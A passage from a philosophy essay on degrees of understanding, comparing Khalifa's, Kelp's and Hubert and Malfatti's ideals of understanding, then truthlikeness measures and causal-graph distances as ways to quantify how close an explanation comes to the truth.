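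Khalifa comes close to conceding this in another paper from the same year, *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (2013). In its main example, Nero comes home to find his house on fire, and a firefighter correctly tells him that a faulty breaker box caused it. Nero doesn't realise that many of the people nearby are partygoers in firefighters' costumes, who would have given him a false answer if he had asked them. Khalifa compares Nero to a bystander who happens to see a bank robber's mask slip. The bystander was lucky to get the evidence, but he still knows who robbed the bank. Nero, too, may well know why his house caught fire. Khalifa doubts only that Nero *understands* why, because nothing in the story suggests that he can tell correct explanations of the fire from incorrect ones. But if Nero can know an explanation without this ability, so can the student at t1.

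According to the same paper, understanding requires a person to rule out only the rival explanations that could easily have been true. Khalifa's example is Fiona, a firefighter who examines the embers and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. A grounding wire happened to short at the same moment, and if it had caused the fire instead, she would have found the same evidence and still blamed the breaker box. Khalifa argues that Fiona doesn't understand why the house caught fire, because she can't rule out the wire.

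A limit like this is necessary, because otherwise Fiona would also have to rule out invisible demons. But Kelp's student doesn't have to rule out *e2* under this limit, since an impossible explanation could not easily have been true. Even if Khalifa applied the same limit to knowledge, the student could still know *e1* at t1 without being able to dismiss *e2*.

### Does she really understand better?

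A defender of the repaired ideal could instead deny premise 3. The student holds the explanation more securely, but perhaps she doesn't understand p any better. A single conversation about *e2* would have unsettled her at t1, but would no longer do so at t3. The example may also seem more convincing than it should because she is confused at t2. She is clearly better off at t3 than at t2, but the premise compares t3 with t1.

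To set the confusion aside, imagine two students who have both learned *e1* from their teacher. Ana never hears of *e2*. Ben hears of *e2* and the proof against it at the same time, so he is never in doubt. If the proof is Galileo's, Ben seems to understand falling bodies better, because he has seen why mass could not have been the explanation. If *e2* is a theory too far-fetched for anyone to have taken seriously, it is much less clear that he understands p better than Ana.

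If *e1* is really complete, Ana can already use it to answer what-if questions about how p would have differed if other things had been different. Ben's proof gives him another reason for some of the same answers, but no new answers. But if Ana doesn't know that *e1* is complete, she may wonder whether something else also makes a difference to p, and the proof would settle one such question for her. Kelp's student is in this position, because her teacher told her that *e1* explains p, not that it is the best or the complete explanation.

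Lipton's Assumption, that only what a correct explanation could provide is part of understanding p, also gives a reason to deny that the student's understanding improved. Kelp says even the best and most complete explanation does not provide the knowledge that *e2* is impossible. If he is right, and no other correct explanation provides it either, this knowledge isn't part of understanding p, so the student's understanding has not improved.

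Kelp can answer only by giving up the assumption, which he does. He acknowledges that, on his account, explanations do not seem to set the standard for what kind of knowledge counts as understanding. He suggests that people may still need to know explanations to get beyond a certain degree of understanding. Khalifa, however, keeps the assumption and also counts critical information as understanding. He can do both only if knowing an explanation brings the critical information with it, but someone who knows the explanation only because they were lucky enough to have a good teacher may have no critical information.

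Denying premise 3 is therefore consistent, but awkward for Khalifa, because he would have to say that Galileo gained no understanding from refuting the mass hypothesis. He would then have to give up one of the cases that explanatory idealism was meant to account for.

### Widening the ideal

Khalifa can more easily accept that the student both knew the explanation and improved, and add to the ideal, as he does in his 2017 book. He says there that a person's understanding depends on how completely she grasps the correct explanations of p and how closely her grasp resembles scientific knowledge. Scientists get such knowledge by considering and comparing potential explanations. Someone who believes a correct explanation only because an expert told her has at least minimal understanding, but she does not have scientific knowledge of it. The student is in this position at t1, and by t3 she has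 begun to compare explanations for herself.

The earlier paper on luck gives a reason for this change. Khalifa imagines Tommy, who can tell real firefighters from fake ones but would believe any explanation a real one gave him, and Mira, who can't tell the firefighters apart but recognises the correct explanation whoever offers it. He thinks Mira clearly understands why the house caught fire, while it is at least an open question whether Tommy does. This seems right, and it suggests that being able to judge explanations matters more for understanding than being able to choose reliable informants. Kelp's student starts out like Tommy, and a proof against one rival explanation doesn't make her like Mira, because she may be just as unable to judge the next rival.

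Kelp's own ideal, knowing everything there is to know about the phenomenon, also includes knowing that *e2* fails. Baumberger can reach the same verdict without an ideal, because he treats a person's justification for her commitment to a theory as a separate dimension of understanding. Ruling out a serious rival improves her justification even if the theory stays the same.

Widening the ideal is the best of the three replies, but it gives up part of the original proposal, because the ideal is no longer just to know a correct and good explanation. How one knows it also matters. Khalifa's newer definition of ideal understanding, as understanding that nobody could improve on, is safe from Kelp's type of counterexample, because anyone who can still improve is not yet at the ideal. But that definition does not by itself specify what an ideal knower would know.

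None of this counts against measuring understanding by closeness as such. Kelp thinks Khalifa is right to start from an ideal but "identifies the wrong ideal". In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) also keep the approach but ask for a different ideal. They argue that someone who studies only what improves understanding in particular contexts may overlook what improves it all things considered.

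It is possible to say that the student improved without measuring any distance. Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, proposes a principle for comparing two people, which can also compare one person at two times. Let β be the set of her beliefs about p, κ the set of things she knows about p that affect how well she understands it, and γ the set of connections between the things she knows. She understands p better at t3 than at t1 if

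β(t1) ⊆ β(t3), κ(t1) ⊊ κ(t3) and γ(t1) ⊆ γ(t3),

where ⊆ allows the two sets to be the same. In other words, she has lost no beliefs or connections and has gained some relevant knowledge. But κ contains only knowledge that affects her understanding, so the principle gives this result only if knowing that *e2* is impossible is relevant. Someone who denies that she improved will deny exactly this. Kelp's principle can't settle the dispute, and neither can a more precise measure of distance, because both sides first have to agree on what belongs in the ideal.

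The choice of ideal also affects what kind of measure is possible. Suppose that ruling out any rival, however far-fetched, improves understanding. People can invent rivals without limit, so the student has infinitely many left to rule out at both t1 and t3, and counting what she lacks would show no progress. We can still rank t3 above t1, because she knows everything she knew at t1 and more. But to say how much closer she has come, we would have to decide which rivals matter and how much.

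## What should count as complete understanding?

If someone who knows the best explanation can still improve, complete understanding could instead require knowing everything about the phenomenon. Kelp starts from the thought that nobody could understand a phenomenon better than someone who knows that much. He calls the set of true statements about a phenomenon its *full account*, which consists of a *description* and a *story*. The Earth's description includes its size, shape and composition, while its story places it among other phenomena, for instance by giving its position in the solar system. Kelp then argues that someone could know the full account and still understand very little.

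### The litmus paper

Suppose a drop of liquid turns a piece of blue litmus paper red, and a man knows four things about it:

1. The liquid caused the paper to turn red.
2. Acids, and only acids, turn blue litmus paper red.
3. The liquid is an acid.
4. The liquid turned the paper red because it is an acid.

We would normally say that he understands the colour change fairly well. But suppose he learned each fact from a different person, in a different language. He speaks all four languages, so he knows each fact, but he has not yet translated them into a single language. Kelp thinks he has little or no understanding of what happened, because the facts he knows are not connected to one another.

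Someone could tell him in a fifth language that the first two facts entail the third, but this would just be a fifth isolated fact. Even if he learned the full account this way, he would understand little more than before. The languages only make the example vivid, since people can also fail to connect facts they learned in one language.

According to Kelp, the man falls short because he doesn't base any of these beliefs on the others. Someone with maximal understanding infers that the liquid is an acid from the facts that it turned the paper red and that only acids do that. Her knowledge is *maximally well-connected*, meaning that her reasons for her beliefs match what she knows about which facts support or explain which. Kelp's ideal is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge, and the closer a person comes to it, the better she understands.

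The case makes it hard to believe that complete understanding is just knowing a list of facts. It is less clear that the man falls short because of his reasons for his beliefs. Suppose he translates everything and sees how the four facts fit together, but still believes that the liquid is an acid only because a chemist told him. His knowledge isn't maximally well-connected, yet it is hard to say what he still fails to understand about the litmus paper.

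Hubert and Malfatti describe Kelp's condition differently, as knowing how the explanations of a phenomenon are related. In their example, someone can explain a cannonball's fall by Newton's law of gravitation and also by the conservation of energy, but doesn't realise that physicists can derive the second explanation from the first. Knowing the relation is closer to what the man gains by translating, but it can't be enough either. He has to think about the facts together, and he could have learned about the relation in yet another language without doing so.

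The demand for comprehensive knowledge causes a different problem. The full account of the sky's colour presumably includes who took the first colour photograph of a blue sky. There is no harm in an ideal knower knowing this. But if people understand better the closer they come to knowing the full account, then learning the photographer's name slightly improves their understanding of the sky's colour, which is wrong. Kelp's later principle for comparing two people avoids this result by counting only relevant knowledge, but it includes no criterion for relevance. Hubert and Malfatti similarly object that omniscience, as an ideal for scientists, would always require them to know more without specifying what.

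### Close enough for what?

Kelp proposes a rule for how close to the ideal a person must come to count as understanding a phenomenon outright. The context sets a task, and the person understands the phenomenon if she knows enough about it to be likely to succeed at the task, given the necessary skills and suitable conditions. For small children, the task may be a few easy multiple-choice questions.

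The rule has to assume the skills because people can understand something without being able to show it. A dyslexic student may fail a written test on a subject she understands. Kelp imagines someone who knows everything but cannot draw inferences or make predictions, and he thinks this person understands everything, provided his knowledge is well connected.

By the standards of a repair shop, Khalifa doesn't understand why his car moves, but his mechanic does. A physicist might know far more than the mechanic about combustion and energy but have no idea where the fuel pump is. The physicist may not count as understanding why the car moves in the repair shop, but would in a thermodynamics exam, where the mechanic may not.

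A single scale of closeness can't give both results, because whichever of the physicist and the mechanic is closer to the ideal meets every standard that the other meets. The context must therefore affect what counts towards closeness, as well as how close people need to be. Kelp's rule can accommodate this, because different tasks call for different knowledge, and he grants that people can approach the maximum in different ways. But then the task determines who understands, and overall distance from the maximum has very little bearing on it.

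### All the explanations and how they fit together

Khalifa's 2017 ideal is narrower than Kelp's. It covers only the *explanatory nexus* of p, which consists of all the correct explanations of p and the relations between them. This excludes the photographer, because her name explains nothing about the sky's colour. Khalifa sets four conditions for q to explain p correctly:

- "p is (approximately) true". Nothing explains why Mitt Romney won the 2012 presidential election, because he lost it.
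- "q makes a difference to p". If blue light had a longer wavelength, the sky would be a different colour.
- q "satisfies your ontological requirements (so long as they are reasonable)". For most philosophers, this means that q must be approximately true as well.
- q "satisfies the appropriate local constraints". These vary with the subject and the purpose of the inquiry. Some explanations have to describe causes or mechanisms, for example, while others have to unify phenomena.

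Hubert and Malfatti print the first condition with Q in place of p, which changes the view by requiring the explanation itself to be approximately true. In Khalifa's version, the truth of q comes in only through the third condition, so philosophers who doubt that science reaches the truth about unobservable things can weaken it.

It also affects who has *minimal understanding*. Khalifa requires only that a person believes that q explains p and that this belief is approximately true. The belief is approximately true if p is true and some of the factors cited in q make a difference to p and meet the ontological requirements. Suppose Bill's roommate thinks that the sky is blue because air scatters blue light and because the sky reflects the oceans. He is right about one of the two factors, so he has minimal understanding. If the whole explanation had to be approximately true, it would be doubtful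 whether he has any.

Understanding improves from this minimum towards the ideal according to two principles. One, the Nexus Principle, is that the more completely a person grasps the nexus, the better she understands p, other things being equal. Completeness depends on how many explanations and relations she grasps, how important they are, and in how much detail she grasps them.

The relations matter because the same explanations can fit together in different ways. Suppose two people know that a drought and dry undergrowth both help to explain why a wildfire spread. One of them also knows that the drought made a difference only by drying the undergrowth. She can work out that the fire would not have spread in the same way if someone had kept the undergrowth wet despite the drought. The other person can't work this out, because for all he knows the drought also helped the fire in some other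 way.

The second is the Scientific Knowledge Principle, which Khalifa uses to compare how people know what they know. Other things being equal, a person understands p better if her grasp of the nexus is more like scientific knowledge. Scientists consider several plausible explanations, compare them using the best available methods and evidence, and form their beliefs accordingly. As a result, their beliefs are *safe*, meaning roughly that they could not easily have been wrong.

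An example of Kelp's supports a principle of this kind. A biologist carefully researches a phenomenon and learns a good deal about it. The founder of a sect invents data and a theory about the same phenomenon to suit his interests, and comes to believe them. By coincidence, his beliefs are exactly the same as the biologist's. Kelp thinks the biologist understands the phenomenon better, since nothing connects the founder's beliefs to it. Anyone who judges understanding only by what people believe and how well their beliefs fit together has to say that the two understand it equally well.

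Most people would agree with Kelp that the biologist understands better than the founder. It is harder to say whether the founder understands anything at all. Kelp doubts that the founder understands much, though his comparative principle shows only that the biologist understands more. On Khalifa's account, minimal understanding requires no evidence, so the founder has it if his theory correctly explains the phenomenon. Henk de Regt and Anna Höhl, in their review of Khalifa's book, object that this makes minimal understanding quite weak. But that weakness matters little if the founder still ranks far below the biologist.

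Khalifa sums up the ideal as "maximally scientific knowledge of a complete explanatory nexus", but Hubert and Malfatti ask what "maximally" scientific knowledge is. Petri Ylikoski's 2019 review of Khalifa's book gives some idea by identifying six measures in the book: how many plausible alternatives a person has considered, how many she has compared scientifically, how scientific her criteria were, how safe her beliefs are, how accurate they are, and in how many ways she can use them for scientific purposes. Ylikoski also objects that Khalifa says too little about explanation to address trade-offs between the dimensions of a good explanation, or to say much about how explanations are related.

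Khalifa concedes that some comparisons, like that of Bill and Dana, may have no clear answer. Without the words "other things being equal", each would understand better than the other, Bill because his explanation is more accurate and Dana because she has better evidence.

Such cases also complicate the ideal. Khalifa defines ideal understanding as understanding that nobody could improve on, which is not the same as understanding at least as well as everybody else. Suppose that people could earn up to ten marks for accuracy and ten for evidence, but no more than fifteen in total. Anyone with fifteen marks, whether split ten and five, five and ten, or eight and seven, could raise one score only by lowering the other. There would be many ideals, and a person could move closer to one by moving away from another. Khalifa avoids this problem if it is logically possible for one person to reach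 the top on every dimension, whatever the limits of human time and memory.

### Measuring a nexus by questions

Petkov (2021), in *The Degrees of Understanding and the Inferential Component of Understanding*, objects that Khalifa's notion of completeness works only in simple cases, where one of two people has an explanation the other lacks. He attributes this to the nexus, which includes explanations of every kind and has no rule for organising them. He limits the nexus to one theory and one type of explanation, and arranges it as a series of increasingly specific questions.

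To understand why Julius Caesar died, for example, we can first ask whether someone killed him or he died of natural causes. If someone killed him, was he stabbed, poisoned or drowned? If he was stabbed, did he die of shock, blood loss or organ failure? Each answer rules out some of the possibilities that remain. Petkov uses this structure to ask three things:

- *How unified is the nexus?* This depends on the fewest questions that can single out what happened from as wide a range of possibilities as we can manage.
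- *How well organised and complete is it?* Here the questions have to single out every possibility in the range, not just the one that occurred.
- *How well does a person grasp it?* This depends on how wide a range she considers, and on how many questions she still needs answered before she can single out what happened.

According to Petkov, the best arrangement is a balanced tree, in which each question splits the remaining possibilities into two equal groups. With eight possibilities, three questions are then enough to reach any one of them. Asking about the possibilities one at a time could take anywhere from one question to seven.

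The test for organisation favours the balanced tree only if we count the questions on the way to each possibility, not the questions in the whole tree. Both arrangements need seven questions in total to separate all eight possibilities, because each question divides one group into two.

The test for a person's grasp yields two numbers, which can rank people differently. Suppose one historian considers eight ways Caesar could have died and needs one more answer, while another considers sixty-four and needs two more. The first is closer to finishing, but the second has ruled out far more possibilities. Petkov's criteria include no rule for weighing one number against the other, so this is the same kind of problem as in the case of Bill and Dana.

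Petkov does offer a way to decide which rival explanations matter. We can ignore the possibility that time travellers abducted Caesar and left a dummy in his place, because it lies outside the domain of the theory we are using. But the same restriction keeps the assassins' motives out of a nexus about the forensics of the stabbing, even though they clearly help to explain why Caesar died. A person could answer every question in the forensic tree and have no idea why anyone wanted to kill him. The tree also orders explanations only from general to specific, so it doesn't show when one cause worked through another, as the drought did. Petkov's criteria are more precise than Khalifa's, but they measure how well someone understands a phenomenon through one theory, which can fall far short of complete understanding.

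### Fitting in with everything else

Hubert and Malfatti think that Kelp's framework is correct but too far removed from scientific practice. Scientists usually understand phenomena by means of theories, so Hubert and Malfatti ask what a theory and a scientist must be like for her to understand a phenomenon ideally. They give five necessary conditions:

1. The theory represents the phenomenon accurately enough.
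2. The theory is intelligible to her. She can use it, and she knows what the world would be like if it were true.
3. She can extract enough truths from it. If it contains idealisations, she knows which parts not to take literally.
4. She has reasonable grounds for endorsing it.
5. It fits with the other things she believes or accepts.

The second condition excludes Kelp's all-knowing person who cannot draw inferences. The fourth requires good grounds in two senses: an ideal understander's explanation must be the best of those she has considered, and she must have considered all the alternatives available at the time. Suppose that in January 2020 a doctor examines a patient with a cough and a sore throat, rules out pneumonia and bronchitis, and correctly diagnoses a cold. Her Wi-Fi isn't working, so she hasn't seen an alert from the World Health Organization that the same symptoms could mean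 COVID-19. Her diagnosis meets only the first requirement.

Hubert and Malfatti's main complaint about Kelp and Khalifa concerns the fifth condition. Someone's knowledge of a phenomenon could be comprehensive and well connected but still clash with her other beliefs. Leibniz and Huygens could use Newton's theory of gravitation expertly, but it conflicted with their belief that bodies act on each other only by contact. Hubert and Malfatti argue that, if Newton's theory had been true, scientists who gave up this belief would have understood gravity better than those who kept it.

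This criticism is only partly fair to the earlier accounts. Kelp's full account includes the phenomenon's story, so an ideal knower already knows how it relates to other phenomena. Hubert and Malfatti allow that Khalifa's Scientific Knowledge Principle may cover some of what they want, since scientists use their background beliefs to dismiss implausible explanations, such as the claim that aliens shot Newton. And if all of a person's beliefs are true, none of them can contradict a true theory.

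Fit therefore matters more for people who fall short of the ideal, but a less accurate theory may fit their beliefs better. If a follower of Descartes believed in contact action, a false theory in which particles push the planets around would fit his beliefs better than Newton's theory would. The false theory would also be less accurate, so anyone judging his understanding would have to weigh fit against accuracy. Hubert and Malfatti face a similar question about Einstein, who saw a conflict between quantum mechanics and his other beliefs that many physicists did not see. They suggest that he may have understood quantum mechanics better overall despite the poorer fit, or that he had better background beliefs. They leave a theory of what improves understanding for later work.

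Another of Hubert and Malfatti's examples suggests that their list of conditions is incomplete. They imagine a very accurate theory with 23 fundamental constants that also meets their other conditions for ideal understanding. A thousand years later, scientists find a theory that makes the same predictions with only three constants. Hubert and Malfatti use the case to show that understanding can improve without new predictions. But if the simpler theory gives scientists a better understanding, the older one did not give them ideal understanding, even though it met all five conditions. Kelp made the same sort of objection to Khalifa with the student who ruled out a rival explanation. Hubert and Malfatti can answer that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, in which case the ideal needs another condition, or that the simpler theory is more intelligible, in which case the older theory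 did not fully meet the intelligibility condition.

### Is there one ideal for every context?

Baumberger doubts that there is a single ideal of understanding for every context. He finds it unclear what it would mean for maximal understanding to be independent of context. He also questions the weaker claim that the ideal is always of the same type, such as knowing the best explanation. He cites Jonathan Kvanvig, who argues that people can understand some phenomena that have no explanation. If so, knowing the best explanation can't be the ideal for those phenomena. Baumberger thinks people could still understand them maximally, because he takes maximal understanding to be the best understanding that a phenomenon allows.

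On many interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing explains why a radioactive atom decayed at noon and not a minute later. A physicist can still know how likely it was to decay in that minute, and that warming it slightly would have made no difference. Kelp's ideal of maximal understanding can include this knowledge. Kelp says that maximal understanding requires knowing complete and correct explanations, but only because someone who missed one would not know everything, so this requirement doesn't rule out maximal understanding where no explanation exists.

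If nothing could explain the timing of the decay, Khalifa's definition has the odd result that everyone ideally understands why the atom decayed at noon, including people who have never heard of the atom. Nobody could have even minimal understanding of why it decayed then, so nobody could understand this better than anyone else. Khalifa could fix this by requiring an ideal understander to have minimal understanding too. He could add that if there is no reason why something happened, there is no such thing as understanding why it happened. That seems right for understanding-why, but Baumberger is discussing how people understand subject matters, and a physicist can surely understand radioactive decay.

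Baumberger grants that Kelp's ideal is more promising than the ideal of knowing the best explanation, but would still rather not assume a fixed maximum. Hubert and Malfatti give the best reason to assume one, although they are answering an anonymous reviewer, not Baumberger. How well someone needs to understand depends on whether she is a child or a Nobel laureate, and on what she wants to do. We can set these differences aside when we ask what perfect understanding would be like, but they matter again when we ask how people who fall short of it can improve.

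This reply is stronger than it may seem. On Baumberger's view, how much accuracy counts relative to ease of grasp depends on the context. But someone who perfectly grasped a perfectly accurate model would rank first in both a research centre and a classroom, just as Susan ranked ahead of Bill and Dana whatever the weights.

The reply assumes that the same person could have both, and that no feature is a merit in one context and a fault in another. The first assumption is harder to make on Hubert and Malfatti's account than on Kelp's, because they require the theory to be intelligible to the person. A perfectly accurate model of the climate might be too complicated for any human to grasp. The ideal would then be little help to a teacher choosing between an accurate model and a simple one, because each would bring her students closer to it in a different respect.

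## Can the distance from a correct explanation be given a number?

Khalifa, Kelp, and Hubert and Malfatti all describe people coming closer to an ideal, but none of them defines the distance. Others have defined similar distances, though not to measure understanding. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have looked for a definition of *truthlikeness*, which is how close a statement or theory, even a false one, comes to the whole truth about a question. Statisticians have defined distances between causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what. A person's account of why something happened is a small theory, usually a causal one, so these definitions may apply to it.

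### Popper's definition

Karl Popper wanted to be able to say "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory of gravity may well be false and still be closer to the truth than Newton's (quoted in Johansson, 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*).

Popper's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out, starts from everything that follows logically from a theory. The true consequences of a theory *A* are its truth content, *A*<sub>T</sub>, and the false ones are its falsity content, *A*<sub>F</sub>. Theory *A* is closer to the truth than theory *B* if

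*B*<sub>T</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>T</sub> and *A*<sub>F</sub> ⊆ *B*<sub>F</sub>,

and the two theories differ in at least one of these contents. In other words, *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences and no false ones that *B* lacks, and it does better than *B* in at least one of these respects.

This definition works for true theories, where the one that entails more is closer to the truth. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by the same definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other.

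Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast is "cold, rainy and windy" and another is "cold, dry and still". The first is obviously closer to the truth. But it has a false consequence that the second lacks, "cold and rainy", so by Popper's definition it isn't closer.

*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the general two-part proof in a few lines. Let *A* and *B* be false theories, and let *f* be a false consequence of *A*.

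1. Suppose *A* has a true consequence *a* that *B* lacks. Then *A* also entails "*a* and *f*", which is false. *B* does not entail it, or else *B* would entail *a*. So *A* also has a false consequence that *B* lacks.
2. Suppose *B* has a false consequence *g* that *A* lacks. Then *B* also entails "if *f*, then *g*", which is true because *f* is false. *A* does not entail it, or else *A* would entail *g*. So *B* also has a true consequence that *A* lacks.

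*A* could be closer than *B* only if it had an extra truth without an extra falsehood, or fewer falsehoods without losing a truth. The two parts show that neither is possible.

The definition works just as badly for explanations. Bill's roommate, who attributes the sky's colour to both scattering and the oceans, seems closer to the truth than someone who thinks only the oceans matter. But his account entails that scattering and the oceans both contribute, which is false and does not follow from the other account. Khalifa's 2013 comparison of cognitive benefits avoids this problem because it compares only what people know, and nobody can know something false. For the same reason, it doesn't count the roommate's mistake about the oceans against him.

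Popper tried comparing only the truth contents of theories, meaning their true consequences. By that measure, any addition to a false theory brings it closer to the truth, even an absurd one, so the roommate could improve his account by adding that the sky is made of blue glass. Other philosophers count only relevant consequences, so "cold and rainy" doesn't count in addition to "cold" and "rainy". But they then need a rule for deciding which consequences are relevant.

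### Counting mistakes

Tichý and, independently, Risto Hilpinen started instead from how much one possible state of the world resembles another. Tichý's simplest measure counts the basic facts on which two states differ. If the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth, "cold, dry and windy" is two, and "cold, dry and still" is three.

Most claims leave something open. "It is hot" is compatible with four kinds of weather, at distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the truth. Tichý takes the average, which is 1. A forecast that rules nothing out is true but averages 1.5, so the false forecast "hot, rainy and still", at a distance of 1, comes closer to the truth. That seems right for explanations too, since a detailed account with a single mistake is usually more useful than one that avoids mistakes by saying nothing.

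Averaging isn't the only way to extend the measure to incomplete claims. Graham Oddie defends it by means of three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* explains:

- If every possibility that a claim leaves open is equally far from the truth, the claim is that far from the truth too.
- Replacing one of these possibilities with another that is at least as close never takes the claim further away.
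- How much such a replacement matters depends only on the distances of the two possibilities and on how many possibilities the claim leaves open.

Only averaging satisfies all three, if every possibility has the same weight. But averaging implies that a person can learn something true and end up further from the truth, which Popper would have rejected. "Hot or dry or windy" averages about 1.43. "Hot or dry" is also true and tells us more, but it averages 1.5.

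Ilkka Niiniluoto avoids this by combining two numbers, the distance of the closest possibility that a claim leaves open and the sum of the distances of all the possibilities it leaves open. Narrowing down a true claim always lowers the sum. But if we simply average the two numbers, "cold, dry and still" scores (3 + 3)/2 = 3 and "cold and dry" scores (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, so the forecast with a third mistake counts as closer to the truth. If we first divide each number by its largest possible value (3 for the closest possibility and 12 for the sum), the averages become about 0.63 and 0.54, and "cold and dry" is closer again.

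These measures also leave out how confident people are. The Brier score, a standard way to assess probabilities, averages the squared gaps between someone's probabilities and the truth. Someone who gives heat a probability of 0.9, rain 0.6 and wind 0.5 scores (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.25)/3 = 0.14, where 0 is perfect. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, contrasts this kind of assessment with truthlikeness and defends what he calls the unified approach, so philosophers are still arguing about how the two are related.

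### The same weather in other words

Miller's main objection to counting mistakes is that the count depends on the words we use. Call the weather *Minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. We can describe any state of the weather by saying whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan. In these terms, the truth is "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan".

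| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best forecast has become the worst, although nobody has changed their mind about the weather.

Logic gives no reason to prefer one set of words to the other. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial because it is defined in terms of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

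Another reply is that some words pick out real features of the world and others don't. David Armstrong thought science had to discover which features are real. If so, we may not yet know which words to use when we count mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we could look for evidence of which features are real, for instance by asking which ones enter into causal relations.

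Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. "Hot, rainy and windy" is one step away from "cold, rainy and windy", while their supposed translations are three steps apart, so at least one of the translations must be wrong. This removes the contradiction, but it makes theories in different vocabularies hard to compare. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the basic quantities, or with mass and momentum. Few would accept that these are different theories whose distances from the truth we cannot compare.

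The appeal to causes is more convincing for explanations than for forecasts, because a correct explanation usually has to identify causes anyway. Clouds cause rain, and rain wets the ground. Minnesotan weather doesn't seem to have causes and effects of its own in this way, since any effect it has comes from its being hot and rainy or cold and dry.

But even ordinary causal vocabulary allows more than one count, as with the doctor who knew that nobody had drugged Baker.

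### Weighing mistakes by their effects

Counting also treats every mistake as equally serious. In *Approximate truth and causal strength in science*, Northcott (2004) objects that two errors can be about equally serious logically and still differ greatly in how far they take a theory from the truth. He concludes that we have to weight errors, and he uses the strength of causes to set the weights.

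A simple way to define the strength of a cause is to subtract what would have happened without it from what did happen. Suppose a wildfire burned 100 hectares during a drought and a light wind. Without the drought it would have burned 20, and without the wind 95. The drought then has a strength of 80 hectares and the wind 5. Someone who leaves out the drought makes a much bigger mistake than someone who leaves out the wind, although each leaves out one cause.

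These numbers depend on which alternative the cause is compared with. Compared with an exceptionally wet summer, in which the fire would have burned only 2 hectares, the drought has a strength of 98. *Weighted Explanations in History* (Northcott 2008) uses a definition of causal strength to separate the subjective parts of such judgements from the objective ones. In the wildfire example, people can choose the alternative to suit their interests, but the drought's strength relative to that alternative is a matter of fact.

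Strengths are also not shares of a total. Without the spark, nothing would have burned, so the spark has a strength of 100, and the strengths of the three causes add up to 185 hectares even though only 100 burned. If the drought made a difference only by drying the undergrowth, the dry undergrowth has the same strength as the drought, 80. In that case, someone who mentions the undergrowth but not the drought has not left another 80 hectares unexplained. To score her account fairly, we also need to know how the causes are connected.

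### Two distances between causal graphs

A causal graph shows these connections with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and it has no loops. If *A* is the drought, *B* the dry undergrowth and *C* the spread of the fire, the correct graph is *A* → *B* → *C*.

The simplest distance between two such graphs is the *structural Hamming distance*, the number of pairs of variables that the two graphs connect differently. An account that omits *B* → *C* is at distance 1 from the truth, and so is one that adds *A* → *C*.

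Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for anyone using a graph to predict the results of interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, for example by watering the undergrowth. Their *structural intervention distance* is the number of these predictions that someone using the graph would get wrong.

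They assume that the user has data on all the variables and applies a fixed recipe. To predict how setting *X* affects *Y*, she compares cases that differ in *X* but agree on everything that her graph has as a direct cause of *X*, and then averages over those direct causes. In symbols,

p(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> p(*y* | *x*, *z*) p(*z*),

where do(*x*) means that someone sets *X* to the value *x*, and *z* stands for the values of the direct causes. If *Y* is itself a direct cause of *X* in her graph, she predicts that setting *X* will leave *Y* unchanged.

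Three variables give six predictions. The table covers the omission, the extra arrow, and a third account, which reverses *A* → *B* and so also has a Hamming distance of 1.

| Effect of setting | Omits *B* → *C* | Adds *A* → *C* | Reverses *A* → *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* on *B* | right | right | wrong |
| *A* on *C* | right | right | wrong |
| *B* on *A* | right | right | wrong |
| *B* on *C* | right | right | right |
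| *C* on *A* | wrong | right | right |
| *C* on *B* | wrong | right | right |
| **Structural intervention distance** | **2** | **0** | **3** |

So three accounts whose contents are equally close to the truth differ in how well they predict the effects of interventions. The second distance is closer to what Khalifa means by the benefits of knowing an explanation, because the predictions answer what-if questions.

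The difference also shows up in larger graphs. Peters and Bühlmann generated random graphs, drew data from them, and ran several algorithms that try to recover the graph from the data. With 40 variables and 100 data points, the PC algorithm, a standard method, did best by Hamming distance. It did worst of the algorithms by intervention distance, even when they scored each algorithm by the most favourable graph compatible with its output. With five variables, a random graph beat the PC algorithm in 8 of 100 trials by Hamming distance, but it beat the algorithm's least favourable graph in 77 by intervention distance. They suggest that the algorithm is better at finding which variables are connected than at finding which way the arrows point.

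### Who is making the predictions?

The omission makes two predictions wrong, though not the two one would expect. By Peters and Bühlmann's recipe, someone can correctly predict what would have happened if the undergrowth had been wet, even though she thinks the undergrowth had nothing to do with the fire. Her graph has no arrow between undergrowth and fire, but she compares fires in dry and wet undergrowth under the same drought conditions and sees in the data that fires in dry undergrowth spread further.

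Her mistakes are about interventions on the fire itself. Her graph has no causes of the fire's spread, so the recipe gives her nothing to hold fixed, and she treats the correlations as causal. Since fires spread further in droughts, she concludes that stopping fires from spreading would make droughts rarer.

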